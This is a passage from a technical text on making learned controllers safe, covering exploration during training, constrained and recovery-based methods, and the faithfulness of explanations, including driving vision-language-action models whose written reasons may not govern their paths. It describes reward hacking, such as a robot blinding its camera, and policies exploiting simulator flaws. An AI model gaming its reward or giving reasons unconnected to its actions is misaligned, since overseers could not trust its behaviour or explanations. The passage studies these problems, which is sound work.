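The entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are spread over many commands and zero when one command is certain. For commands on a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. The constant $\alpha$ sets how many points of reward a unit of entropy is worth. Doubling the spread of a Gaussian policy raises its entropy by 0.69, which adds 0.07 points per step when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The policy can therefore stay random where the choice of command hardly affects the reward and become precise where errors reduce it sharply, but only after those errors have occurred in training.

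Early in training, the policy itself may be more dangerous than the added noise. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so the command it rates highest can be as bad as a random one, and the policy will repeat that command for as long as the situation lasts.

### Short jolts and lasting deviations

How far exploration takes the car depends on how long each deviation lasts. If the noise is independent from step to step, a push forwards is as likely as a push back, and most of the pushes cancel. Leaving aside the policy's own corrections, the typical deviation in speed after $N$ steps of length $\Delta t$ is

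$$\sigma_v = \sigma\,\Delta t\,\sqrt{N}$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s² and ten seconds of driving, this gives a speed change of 0.5 m/s, and the car ends up about 2.9 metres from where it would otherwise have been. A constant acceleration of 0.5 m/s² over the same ten seconds changes the speed by 5 m/s and the position by 25 metres, nearly half of the 52-metre safe distance at 30 m/s.

The cancelling does not help the brakes and throttle. Noise alone typically changes the command by 0.7 m/s² from one step to the next, ten times a second. The actuators either follow these changes and wear, or filter them out, so the car never carries out the exploration.

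Epsilon-greedy choice has the same weakness. The chance of ten random draws in a row producing full braking is $(0.05/6)^{10}$, or about $10^{-21}$. Exploration alone will practically never hold full braking for a second, so it won't show what happens when a closely following car has to react to such braking.

Engineers can make the noise last by carrying most of it over from one step to the next:

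$$n_{t+1} = \varphi\,n_t + \sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;\sigma\,\xi_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $\varphi$ at 0.98, a disturbance persists for about five seconds. The typical speed deviation after ten seconds rises from 0.5 to 3.8 m/s, while the change between successive commands falls to 0.1 m/s². The smoother noise is much gentler on the actuators, but it also makes a collision during training more likely because it produces situations that independent noise does not, including very short gaps.

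### Where the exploration takes place

If all training happens in simulation, as it did for Lin and colleagues' cruise control, exploration can't hurt anyone. The analyst then needs to know which traffic situations the simulator can generate, how often it generated each, and which physical effects it leaves out, such as a delay in the brakes. The analyst also needs to know whether anyone has tested the frozen policy on the plant itself.

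Developers can also train a policy in simulation and then tune it on the plant. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) did this with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. They trained a cautious starting policy in a physics-based simulator and continued training on the car, which received 60 commands a second. With this approach, the analyst needs to know how much the plant differs from the simulator, whether anyone measured that difference or only assumed a bound on it, and what takes over when a trial starts to go wrong.

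In other projects, the main training happens on the plant. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector in three-hour sessions. An analyst should ask what counted as an unsafe event, who or what recorded it, and which limits on force and speed applied regardless of what the policy commanded. The analyst should also ask whether collisions or wear changed the machine during training, because the early data would then describe a slightly different plant.

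Learning in operation is the hardest setting to defend, because the controller is still exploring while it serves its users and the policy changes after the safety case is complete. TR 5469's example classification permits learning in operation only where the AI cannot influence a safety function. Research on safe exploration does not yet cover this setting well. Wendl and colleagues assume that training comes in episodes, with a reset to a starting position after each one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, and both papers leave learning without resets to future work. A car on a motorway can't be reset like this after a bad trial. An analyst has to ask which version of the policy the evidence describes, what limits the exploration, and how the developers would detect and reverse a bad update.

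### What remains after the policy is frozen

Freezing the policy ends the trials, but any gaps in what it learned from them remain. If a certain kind of cut-in occurs once in 10,000 episodes, it will appear about five times in 50,000 training episodes. A situation ten times rarer would probably not appear. A fleet that drives 100,000 comparable episodes a day would encounter the cut-in about ten times daily.

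Five appearances also have very little effect on training. If the reward subtracted 100 points for a collision, and the policy always crashed in that cut-in, the average loss would be 0.01 points per episode. The MathWorks reward gives 1 point, a hundred times as much, for a tenth of a second of perfect driving. A developer watching the average reward would not notice the defect, and training would do little to remove it while smoother driving still raised the reward more.

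Success in training can make this worse. As the policy gets better at keeping its distance, it drifts into short gaps less often, so later training contains fewer examples of how to get out of them.

#### Different seeds, different policies

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and the random trials, so changing only the seed can produce a different policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues took ten training runs that differed only in their seeds and split them into two groups of five. The two groups had clearly different average learning curves.

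Results can still vary widely between training runs with different random seeds. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training simulated walking robots. On a running task, one method earned an average reward of 3,870 over five seeds but 2,608 over ten. Another method averaged 1,298 falls per run on the same task, with a standard deviation of 2,492, which suggests that a few runs had far more falls than the rest.

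If developers train three policies and release the one with the highest reward, as Lin and colleagues did in their study, the safety case still needs evidence that this particular policy is safe. If they later retrain, the new policy may be unsatisfactory even if every earlier run was satisfactory. Five satisfactory runs out of five do not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a 45 per cent chance that the next run produces an unsatisfactory policy.

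#### Flaws in the reward and the simulator

A controller can also discover developers' mistakes through exploration. Amodei and colleagues call a solution reward hacking if it formally maximises the reward but defeats its purpose. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. The MathWorks reward for following inside the safe distance creates a similar opportunity.

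Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from poor decisions caused by too little data. More exploration reduces the second problem but makes training more likely to find any loophole in the reward.

A policy can also exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. Suppose the real brakes respond half a second later than the simulated ones, and the reward favours holding the set speed for as long as possible. Training then pushes the policy to brake as late as it can without crashing in simulation. In the earlier cut-in example, the ego car was closing in at 10 m/s and needed 16.7 metres to brake. A policy that starts braking at 18 metres avoids the simulated collision with 1.3 metres to spare. On the real car, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the brakes act, and the car hits the one in front at a relative speed of 4.7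 m/s. The policy would still have passed every simulated test. Adding random braking delays to the simulator would have penalised this policy, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

#### Randomness that stays switched on

A policy trained with Gaussian noise or an entropy bonus usually outputs a distribution, and the software draws each command from it. Before release, developers normally replace the draw with the distribution's mean. If they forget, the cruise control in the earlier example keeps issuing about 97 commands an hour that are off by more than 1.5 m/s². It also gives different commands for identical measurements, so engineers cannot reliably reproduce a failure.

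Switching the noise off creates a smaller problem, because the reward curves from training measure the noisy policy, and the policy without noise is a different controller. It may well be better, but the developers have to run the safety tests on the version they intend to release.

### Putting safety into the objective as a constraint

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small risk of collision, because both go into the same sum. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps them apart. It gives each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward and looks for a policy that solves

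$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

For cruise control, $c_t$ could be 1 whenever the gap is below the safe distance and 0 otherwise. The budget $d$ then limits how much time, on average, the policy may spend below that distance.

One common method of constrained reinforcement learning subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and raises $\lambda$ while the policy's average cost exceeds the budget. The policy can therefore break the constraint many times before the penalty is large enough to stop it. Even a policy that meets the constraint may crash, because the budget limits only the average cost.

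Daneshmand and colleagues tested two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, Ant is a four-legged body, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. Each method had a budget of 0.05 falls per episode. The comparison also included PPO, a standard algorithm with no protection, and two methods that use a recovery controller. These are the average numbers of falls over a full training run, with ten seeds for each entry:

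| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The constraints worked very well on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy. On Go1, CPO ended at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its budget, and over all of training the robot fell more than twice as often as it did with the unprotected algorithm. Putting a constraint in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that training will satisfy it, and developers still have to measure whether it did.

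All of these results come from simulation, but Shithil and Liu also tested a constraint-penalised method, which needs no extra controller, on their real robot arm. The average number of unsafe events in a three-hour session fell modestly, from 49 to 37.

### Recovery controllers

A recovery controller takes over when the learned policy leaves a region that the designers consider safe, and it returns control once the system is back in that region. A run-time monitor with a fallback controller can do the same after deployment. Recovery is more difficult to use during training because the data then contain the actions of both controllers.

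The usual training update raises the probability of actions that led to a high reward. If the recovery controller saves the robot from a fall, that update treats the rescue as though the learned policy had performed it. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the policy update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\;\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right) R\right]$$

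The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]$ is 1 inside the safe region $\mathcal{R}$ and 0 outside it, and $R$ is the total reward of the run. Rewards received during a recovery still count towards $R$, but the policy is not credited or penalised for individual recovery actions. Daneshmand and colleagues define the region by the robot's height and tilt, and they enlarge it as training goes on. In a separate step, the policy learns to imitate the recovery controller, but only from successful interventions.

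Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced training falls by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1, with equal or better final reward. These factors leave out the falls that occurred while Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery controller, which also used reinforcement learning. When they counted all of those falls against a single run, the factors dropped to 21 on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1. For Ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls before the main training began, about twenty times as many as during it. Reusing the recovery controller for many projects would mean fewer of these falls per project, and writing a conventional recovery controller may avoid most of them.

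Training with a poor recovery controller can cause more falls than training without one. On Ant, 8.7 per cent of interventions ended in a fall, and the robot fell more often with an adapted version of Recovery RL, an earlier method, than with unprotected PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues had rewritten Recovery RL to fit their training loop, so the original version might have done better. On another simulated robot, recovery controllers that failed a quality threshold caused about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before using it in training.

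SafeExplorer's tuning results show that choosing settings by reward can increase falls. On HalfCheetah, raising the weight of the imitation step to ten times its default gave the highest reward in the comparison but increased the number of falls from 33 to 142, and the developers kept the lower setting. SafeExplorer has so far been tested only in simulation, and they say that fewer simulated falls do not guarantee safety on a real robot.

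### Stepping in when the prediction is uncertain

A recovery controller needs a rule for when to take over. Height and tilt are enough for a walking robot, but a robot pushing a plug into a socket can be upright and slow and still be about to break something. SEVI uses a second neural network, the safety critic, which takes the camera images, the robot's own measurements and the proposed action as input and predicts the risk of a future violation. This prediction is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the robot most needs it.

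Shithil and Liu therefore have the critic estimate its own lack of knowledge as well. Besides the predicted risk, it outputs three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give the uncertainty

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ measure how much evidence supports the prediction, so the uncertainty is large when they are small. The recovery controller takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. To test whether the uncertainty estimate reflects missing data, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recorded runs from one failure region. The uncertainty fell steadily as the data increased.

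On the real USB task, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session, compared with 35 for a similar method that used only predicted risk and 56 for SERL, a standard training system for real robots that has no recovery. SEVI's final policy succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent for the risk-only method and 71 per cent for SERL. When Shithil and Liu kept SEVI's critic but ignored its uncertainty, unsafe events rose to 32, so most of the benefit came from intervening when the critic was uncertain. In two simulated tasks, SEVI reduced unsafe events by less relative to the risk-only method, by 30 and 13 per cent.

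Fifteen events in three hours is still one every twelve minutes, which may be acceptable for a slow robot arm in a laboratory but would not be for a car. The count also excludes earlier failures, including the 50 failed runs used to set the thresholds. On the USB task, the critic recognised only 57 per cent of unsafe runs when there were unfamiliar objects on the table or the cables were in a different position, down from 82 per cent under familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee.

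### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues do aim for a guarantee. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a prior policy that is safe but slow. Before each action, it adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the car took the proposed action and then switched to the prior policy:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

If the inequality holds, the car takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy controls the car. For example, ignoring the discount factor, suppose the budget is 10 and the run has accumulated a cost of 6. The car may take an action after which the prior policy would add at most 3, but not one that could lead to a further 5.

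The estimate $Q$ is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for uncertainty. Several neural networks learn to predict how the car will move, and the more they disagree, the higher the penalty. The real car therefore avoids what the networks can't predict. The new policy trains on runs simulated by the same networks. In these runs, an action that would trigger the prior policy ends the run and earns only what the prior policy would be expected to earn from there. Training therefore favors faster routes that don't need the takeover.

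Wendl and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe under every plausible model of the car, that the car's real behaviour lies within the stated uncertainty, and that this behaviour is mathematically smooth enough. An analyst would have to justify each assumption for the plant being analysed. The constraint limits only the expected total cost of a run, so it does not rule out an occasional bad collision.

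SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On the race car, averaged over five seeds, it stayed within the limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy.

Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty with a set of sampled models. A new policy may run on the plant only if it meets a slightly tightened safety limit in every model. They also tested a version that enforces the limit only for the average prediction, and it broke the limit in both simulated tasks. In a test on a real race car, the limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle. The car lost more energy during training with this version than with the full method, which stayed within the limit. The race car result comes from three seeds. Their proof applies to models built from Gaussian processes, a statistical technique with well-understood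 uncertainty, whereas the race car used neural networks.

### People who take over

A robot usually needs human demonstrations to learn how to recover. The recovery controller in SEVI learned from 200 recoveries that people performed by remote control, each starting close to failure. Alternatively, a person can watch the robot throughout training and take over whenever it gets stuck or into danger, and the training program adds these corrections to its data.

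*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the disadvantages of relying on human operators, who get tired, vary in response time, and must work an hour for every hour of training. Response time would be a more serious problem for cars, since a driver would have reacted too late in the earlier cut-in example.

Liu and colleagues looked at when operators intervene in such training. The operators step in when the robot hovers around one spot, when it keeps moving away from its target because the program's estimates of the value of its actions are wrong, and when it is about to hit an obstacle or get stuck on one. Only the last case is mainly about safety, so much of the operators' work is helping the robot learn.

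AutoSERL replaces the human operator with rules based on a single demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system withdraws it to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks with two real robots, AutoSERL needed no more training time than the human-supervised method. After eight minutes of training, it plugged in a USB connector in all 50 attempts, compared with 20 out of 50 for SERL.

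These figures measure task success, not collisions avoided. The demonstrated path avoids obstacles, but this protects the robot only while the obstacles stay where they were. In tasks with a fixed starting position, the system also stops all interventions after one successful episode that needed fewer than ten. Because exploration continues afterwards, an analyst would want a stronger reason to remove the protection.

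### Whether safer training leaves dangerous states unlearned

All of these remedies keep the learning system out of dangerous situations, so it gets no experience of them. A car that was never allowed to follow too closely in training may not have learned how to open the gap again. The remedies would not be worthwhile if they only moved the harm from training to service.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested this by freezing the finished policies and running them with the recovery controller switched off. On Ant, the policy from SafeExplorer fell 90 times in the evaluation and the one from PPO fell 939 times, even though PPO had fallen 37,600 times in training. The policy from the next-best variant of the protected training fell 460 times. The difference seems to come largely from imitating successful recoveries, since the variants without that step reached the target reward on at most two seeds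 out of ten. A policy may well not learn to avoid falls if the recovery controller only rescues the robot, but also training it to imitate the recoveries can make it safer than unprotected training does.

The results on Go1 were worse. The SafeExplorer policy still had the highest reward of the methods compared when it ran alone, but its reward was lower than when the recovery controller was available. Even after 16 million training steps, the recovery controller was acting about 5 per cent of the time. The policy had come to depend on the recovery controller, so a developer who removed it before release would ship a system that performs worse than the training records show.

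Safe exploration can also miss good policies. Wendl and colleagues point out that the best policy may at first lie outside the set that the method can confirm as safe. SOOPER therefore gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where its models disagree, so that the set grows as data accumulate. This can't always work because, as Vignola and colleagues note, the safe policies may form separate groups with no safe policies connecting them. Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that starts on the left and changes a little at a time would have to drive into the obstacle before it reached the right. The car would then be slower than it could be, but no less safe.

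For safety, the more important gap is a dangerous state that the policy avoided in training but that other people can create. A cruise control that keeps its distance perfectly may still end up 20 metres too close when another car cuts in. Developers can let the controller practise such states in simulation, where a crash does no harm, and keep the cautious methods for the physical plant. The analyst can then start tests of the frozen controller in those states, first with any recovery controller on and then with it off. A recovery controller that will be part of the product has to work from the states that the learned policy actually reaches. When Daneshmand and colleagues replayed their recovery controllers from such states, the ones for HalfCheetah and Go1 succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, and the one for Ant in only 70 to 91 per cent.

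## Explaining a learned controller's behaviour

Suppose a learned cruise control, frozen after training, brakes too late in one test when another car cuts in. An explanation of its behaviour can help the developers predict which similar, untested cut-ins would also go wrong, find what caused the late braking, and check whether retraining has fixed it without making something else worse. It can also help an outside assessor, who has to check the developers' answers.

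Whether information explains a behaviour depends on who receives it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a definition from a seminar on the subject. Information, presented in some form, explains a behaviour to a group of people if working through it makes a typical member understand the behaviour. In the paper's example, a navigation system sends a driver off the motorway and straight back on because of an accident ahead. An engineer would understand this from the log of traffic messages, but a driver would need a symbol on the map.

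For safety work, an explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the command. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because people who believe it will confidently make wrong predictions.

### Tracing an overshoot

With a PID loop, engineers can do all four jobs by calculation. Suppose the driver raises the set speed by 4 m/s, and the controller has gains $K_p = 0.5$ and $K_i = 0.05$ and no derivative term. If the car carries out every command instantly, it reaches the new speed after 4.3 seconds and then exceeds it by up to 0.46 m/s. The integral term causes this overshoot. At the moment the car reaches the new speed, the speed error and the proportional term are both zero, but the accumulated error is still 6.1 metres. The controller multiplies this by $K_i$ and so still commands an acceleration of 0.3 m/s².

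Halving $K_i$ reduces the overshoot to 0.28 m/s, but a speed error on a hill then takes more than twice as long to fade. The equations that give these results also predict untested cases. With the original gains, the overshoot is always 11.6 per cent of the change in speed, as long as the command stays within the acceleration limits. An assessor can repeat the whole calculation on paper.

A network may overshoot in the same way. An engineer can calculate how much the command at 4.3 seconds would change if any one of the network's weights changed slightly. But many of the weights will affect the command, and none corresponds to $K_i$. Adjusting them to remove the overshoot would also change commands in other situations, and the calculation for this one command does not show how those commands would change.

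### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the controller's input in which bright areas mark the parts that most affect the output. A program can make one by blurring small regions and measuring how much the output changes, or by calculating the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. A cruise control with three inputs has only three such derivatives, which engineers can use as local gains. A camera image has so many pixels that people have to look at the map and guess what it means.

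Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined such guesses in reinforcement learning research. In 11 papers they found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation for a policy's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such explanations in two Atari games, using software that let them change the game itself as well as the picture.

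In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows, and a popular explanation of trained policies is that they have learned to aim at tunnels. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the bright pattern did not move with the tunnel. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position in the picture.

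The other game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. In the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Changing the displayed score made the policy perform worse, so the map had correctly highlighted something that affected the policy. But the brightness stayed almost the same whether the experimenters froze the score or replaced it with random numbers, although these changes harmed the policy to different degrees. Measurements also showed almost no relation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached.

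These experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead in general. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment. A map can therefore be a first step in finding a cause, as with the finding about the score, which few analysts would have thought to test for. But a map doesn't predict what the controller will do in a new situation, and a change in the map after retraining doesn't show that the repair worked.

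### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as whether the gap is below 30 metres, with a command at the end of each branch. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, fits such a tree to a trained network. It records the network's commands in many states and trains the tree to imitate them. It then lets the tree control the plant, records the network's commands in the states that the tree reaches, and fits the tree again. VIPER gives more weight to states in which a wrong command would greatly reduce the reward.

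The result is a set of explicit rules, but they describe the network only approximately. Fidelity is the probability that the tree $T$ and the policy $\pi$ give the same command in a situation $x$ drawn from normal service:

$$F = \Pr_{x \sim \rho}\bigl[T(x) = \pi(x)\bigr]$$

If a controller makes ten decisions a second, a surrogate model that matches 99 per cent of them still differs from the controller 360 times an hour. These differences may be concentrated in rare situations, such as another vehicle cutting in sharply, which barely affect the model's average fidelity.

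A decision tree must be larger to match the network more closely. Suppose the network's command rises evenly from −3 to 2 m/s² as one measurement changes. Each leaf of the tree gives a single command, so a tree with eight leaves can be off by up to 0.31 m/s², and one with 64 leaves by up to 0.04 m/s². Dividing three measurements into eight steps each takes 512 leaves, which few people could keep track of.

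Developers can avoid the problem of fidelity by installing the tree in the car instead of the network. The rules then describe the controller exactly, and the main concern is how much worse the tree drives than the network. If the network stays in the car and the safety case describes the tree, every disagreement between the two is a gap in the argument. Comparing trees from before and after retraining is also an unreliable way to prove a repair, because two similar policies can produce trees that test quite different conditions.

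Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use trees to explain something simpler than the policy. Their trees describe a shield, which is a component that blocks actions with too high a risk of an accident and leaves the choice among the others to the policy. From a model of the plant, a program calculates the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards:

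$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}\,\text{risk}(s',a',h-1)$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps considered, and states that already violate the safety requirement have a risk of 1. One tree sorts states into four categories: safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) and unsafe. Another tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of state, and a diagram shows what could follow from a forbidden action. For example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and the shield allows it only to brake. If the car held its speed, it would be 2 metres away at the next step and would then hit the obstacle even if it braked.

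The trees reproduce the shield exactly. For a three-lane motorway on which the car can change its speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree for it has 555 nodes (questions and endings). The tree of categories has 57 nodes, and the trees of permitted actions have 45 on average.

This gives an outside assessor much of what they need, as long as they also check the model and the safety requirement. In the motorway example, the requirement is a distance of 20 metres at speeds of up to 29 m/s, where the MathWorks formula would require 51 metres. The trees explain this lenient requirement perfectly, but not why the policy accelerates when it could also have held its speed. Rieder and colleagues judge how understandable their explanations are by the size of the trees, and leave a study with users to future work.

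### How well training covered a state

If an unfamiliar situation caused the late braking, the analyst may be able to detect this without understanding the policy. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, add two networks that start out identical. One stays fixed. As the policy trains, the program changes the other so that its output moves away from the fixed network's output in the states used for training, and stays close to it in randomly generated states. With $d(s)$ as the difference between the two outputs, the reliability of the policy in state $s$ is

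$$R(s) = \frac{d(s)}{1 + d(s)}$$

This measure is zero everywhere before training and approaches 1 in states the policy has practised often. An earlier method, random network distillation, has no fixed scale, and in the experiment it rated some states as familiar before any training.

The measure was tested on a simulated object that had to reach a goal, starting either inside or far outside the training area. The object reached the goal whenever the reliability at its starting point was above 0.5. In another test, four policies were each trained on a different quarter of the area. A program that always used the policy with the highest reliability reached the goal from every starting point tested, which none of the four policies could do alone.

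A low value means that predictions from nearby tests may be unreliable. After a failure, a low value also suggests that missing training data is a likely cause. A high value is less informative, because a policy may have repeated a wrong response thousands of times in training. For example, a cruise control that learned from the MathWorks reward to follow too closely would have high values at those short gaps. Yoshioka and Hashimoto have not yet tested their measure with noisy measurements, which every real car has.

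### Controllers that give reasons in words

Some recent driving systems produce a written reason along with each manoeuvre. They use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take in camera images and output both text about the scene and how the car should respond, and a planned path for the car. The text might state that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing.

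The sentence a driving system generates to explain its path may have no influence on that path, even if it looks like an ideal explanation. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, some designs derive the text and the path separately from the same image features. Producing long text before every action would be too slow for driving.

Comparing the text with the path shows whether they agree. To find out whether the text influences the path, researchers have to change only the text. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did both in the driving simulator CARLA and got opposite results from the two tests.

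A model called ORION did well in the comparison, with text that agreed with its speed changes 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle or signal. The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step on an empty road. This shortened the distance that the model planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The text's meaning did not cause this effect, since the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres.

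NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did worse in the comparison. When it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, its text and its speed agreed only 13 per cent of the time, partly because the text still called for braking when its own car had already slowed to a crawl. But its text did influence its driving in the expected direction. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting text about a car ahead, although the road was empty, the model was 20 metres behind its normal progress after 5.9 seconds.

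On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to finish in all four attempts, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. With an instruction to accelerate as its text, it finished every time. The written reasons helped to find the cause of this failure, and an experiment confirmed it. But CARLA's artificial images differ from the real ones in Alpamayo's training, which probably made the model rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore regard the effect sizes as upper limits.

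In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited each model's own text and measured how far the planned path moved, using recordings of real traffic. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also covered the cameras for comparison, and checked whether the path went to the side that the unedited text had announced.

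| Model | Shift after deleting the text | Shift after changing the stated decision | Shift after blanking the cameras | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few scenes |

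The figures for ORION come from a different set of recordings, on which AutoVLA went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. AutoVLA resembles ORION in the simulator. Its text and path agree well, but removing the text moves the path more than reversing the decision in it. This may be because AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the text and the path.

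The text of Alpamayo 1.5 has more influence, but the direction it gives predicts the path no better than chance. This test may be too strict, because many statements concern small movements within a lane and Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended. On a bend, the road can shift that endpoint more than the movement does. Even so, an analyst could not use the word "left" in this model's text to predict where the car will go.

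In a further experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase the object each model had named as its reason. The new texts no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models had been describing what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that the text of Alpamayo 1.5 had no influence, but checked this in only one scene. In the main experiment, 13 models answered questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the accuracy of the planned paths. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing, but had the fourth most accurate paths. Its score on the questions may be too low, because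 answers that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong.

Developers can try to train models so that their text matches their path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that is positive when a model's text makes it more confident in its own path. Nonsense could also earn this reward if it raised the model's confidence. A stricter version compares the text with text that implies a different manoeuvre. Alpamayo 1.5 had extra training to align its text with its actions, and in the simulator its text had three to five times as much influence as that of its predecessor, Alpamayo R1. But Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more training data, so the extra training may not explain the whole increase.

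*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes comparing the text with the path while the car is driving. This can catch a contradiction, but agreement between the two would not show that the stated reason is the real one, as ORION demonstrates.

### Does a safe controller need an explanation?

Because explanations of networks can be unfaithful, some people want controllers that are interpretable by construction. With a PID formula or a small decision tree, people can read the exact rule that the computer applies. TR 5469 gives this position some support by placing simple models with checkable parameters in its least demanding class. At the seminar that Greenyer and colleagues documented, the group on safety and security wanted engineers to include explanations in every stage of development.

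The opposing view is that evidence about outcomes is enough. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have measured the benefits and side effects. Examiners license drivers without knowing how their brains control a car. Under this view, developers would have to show that a controller rarely causes harm, and to limit what it can do when it fails, for instance with a run-time monitor and a fallback controller.

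Engineers can use a readable rule to work out the controller's command for any set of measurements, including untested ones. They still need a model of the car to predict what it will do, because overshoot depends on both the controller's gains and the car's response. Engineers can use test outcomes to predict how often failures will occur in similar conditions, but not which situations will cause them.

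The comparison with human drivers is weak. A short driving test is informative because people are similar enough that someone who stops for a red lorry will also stop for a blue one. We cannot assume this of a network. The comparison with drugs fits a frozen controller better, since every copy is the same, like every tablet in a batch. This comparison also implies that a flaw is present in every car in the fleet, and that a retrained controller needs a new trial.

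To find the cause of a failure, engineers can feed the recorded measurements back into a frozen deterministic controller, change one of them and see whether the command changes. They cannot do this with a human driver's decision. If a car braked too late, for example, they could vary the measured gap and find the point at which the controller starts to brake in time. This method does not require a readable rule, but the recording is only valid up to the first changed command. After that, the car would have moved differently, so the engineers need a simulator to generate the later measurements. The method shows when the controller fails, but not why training produced that behaviour.

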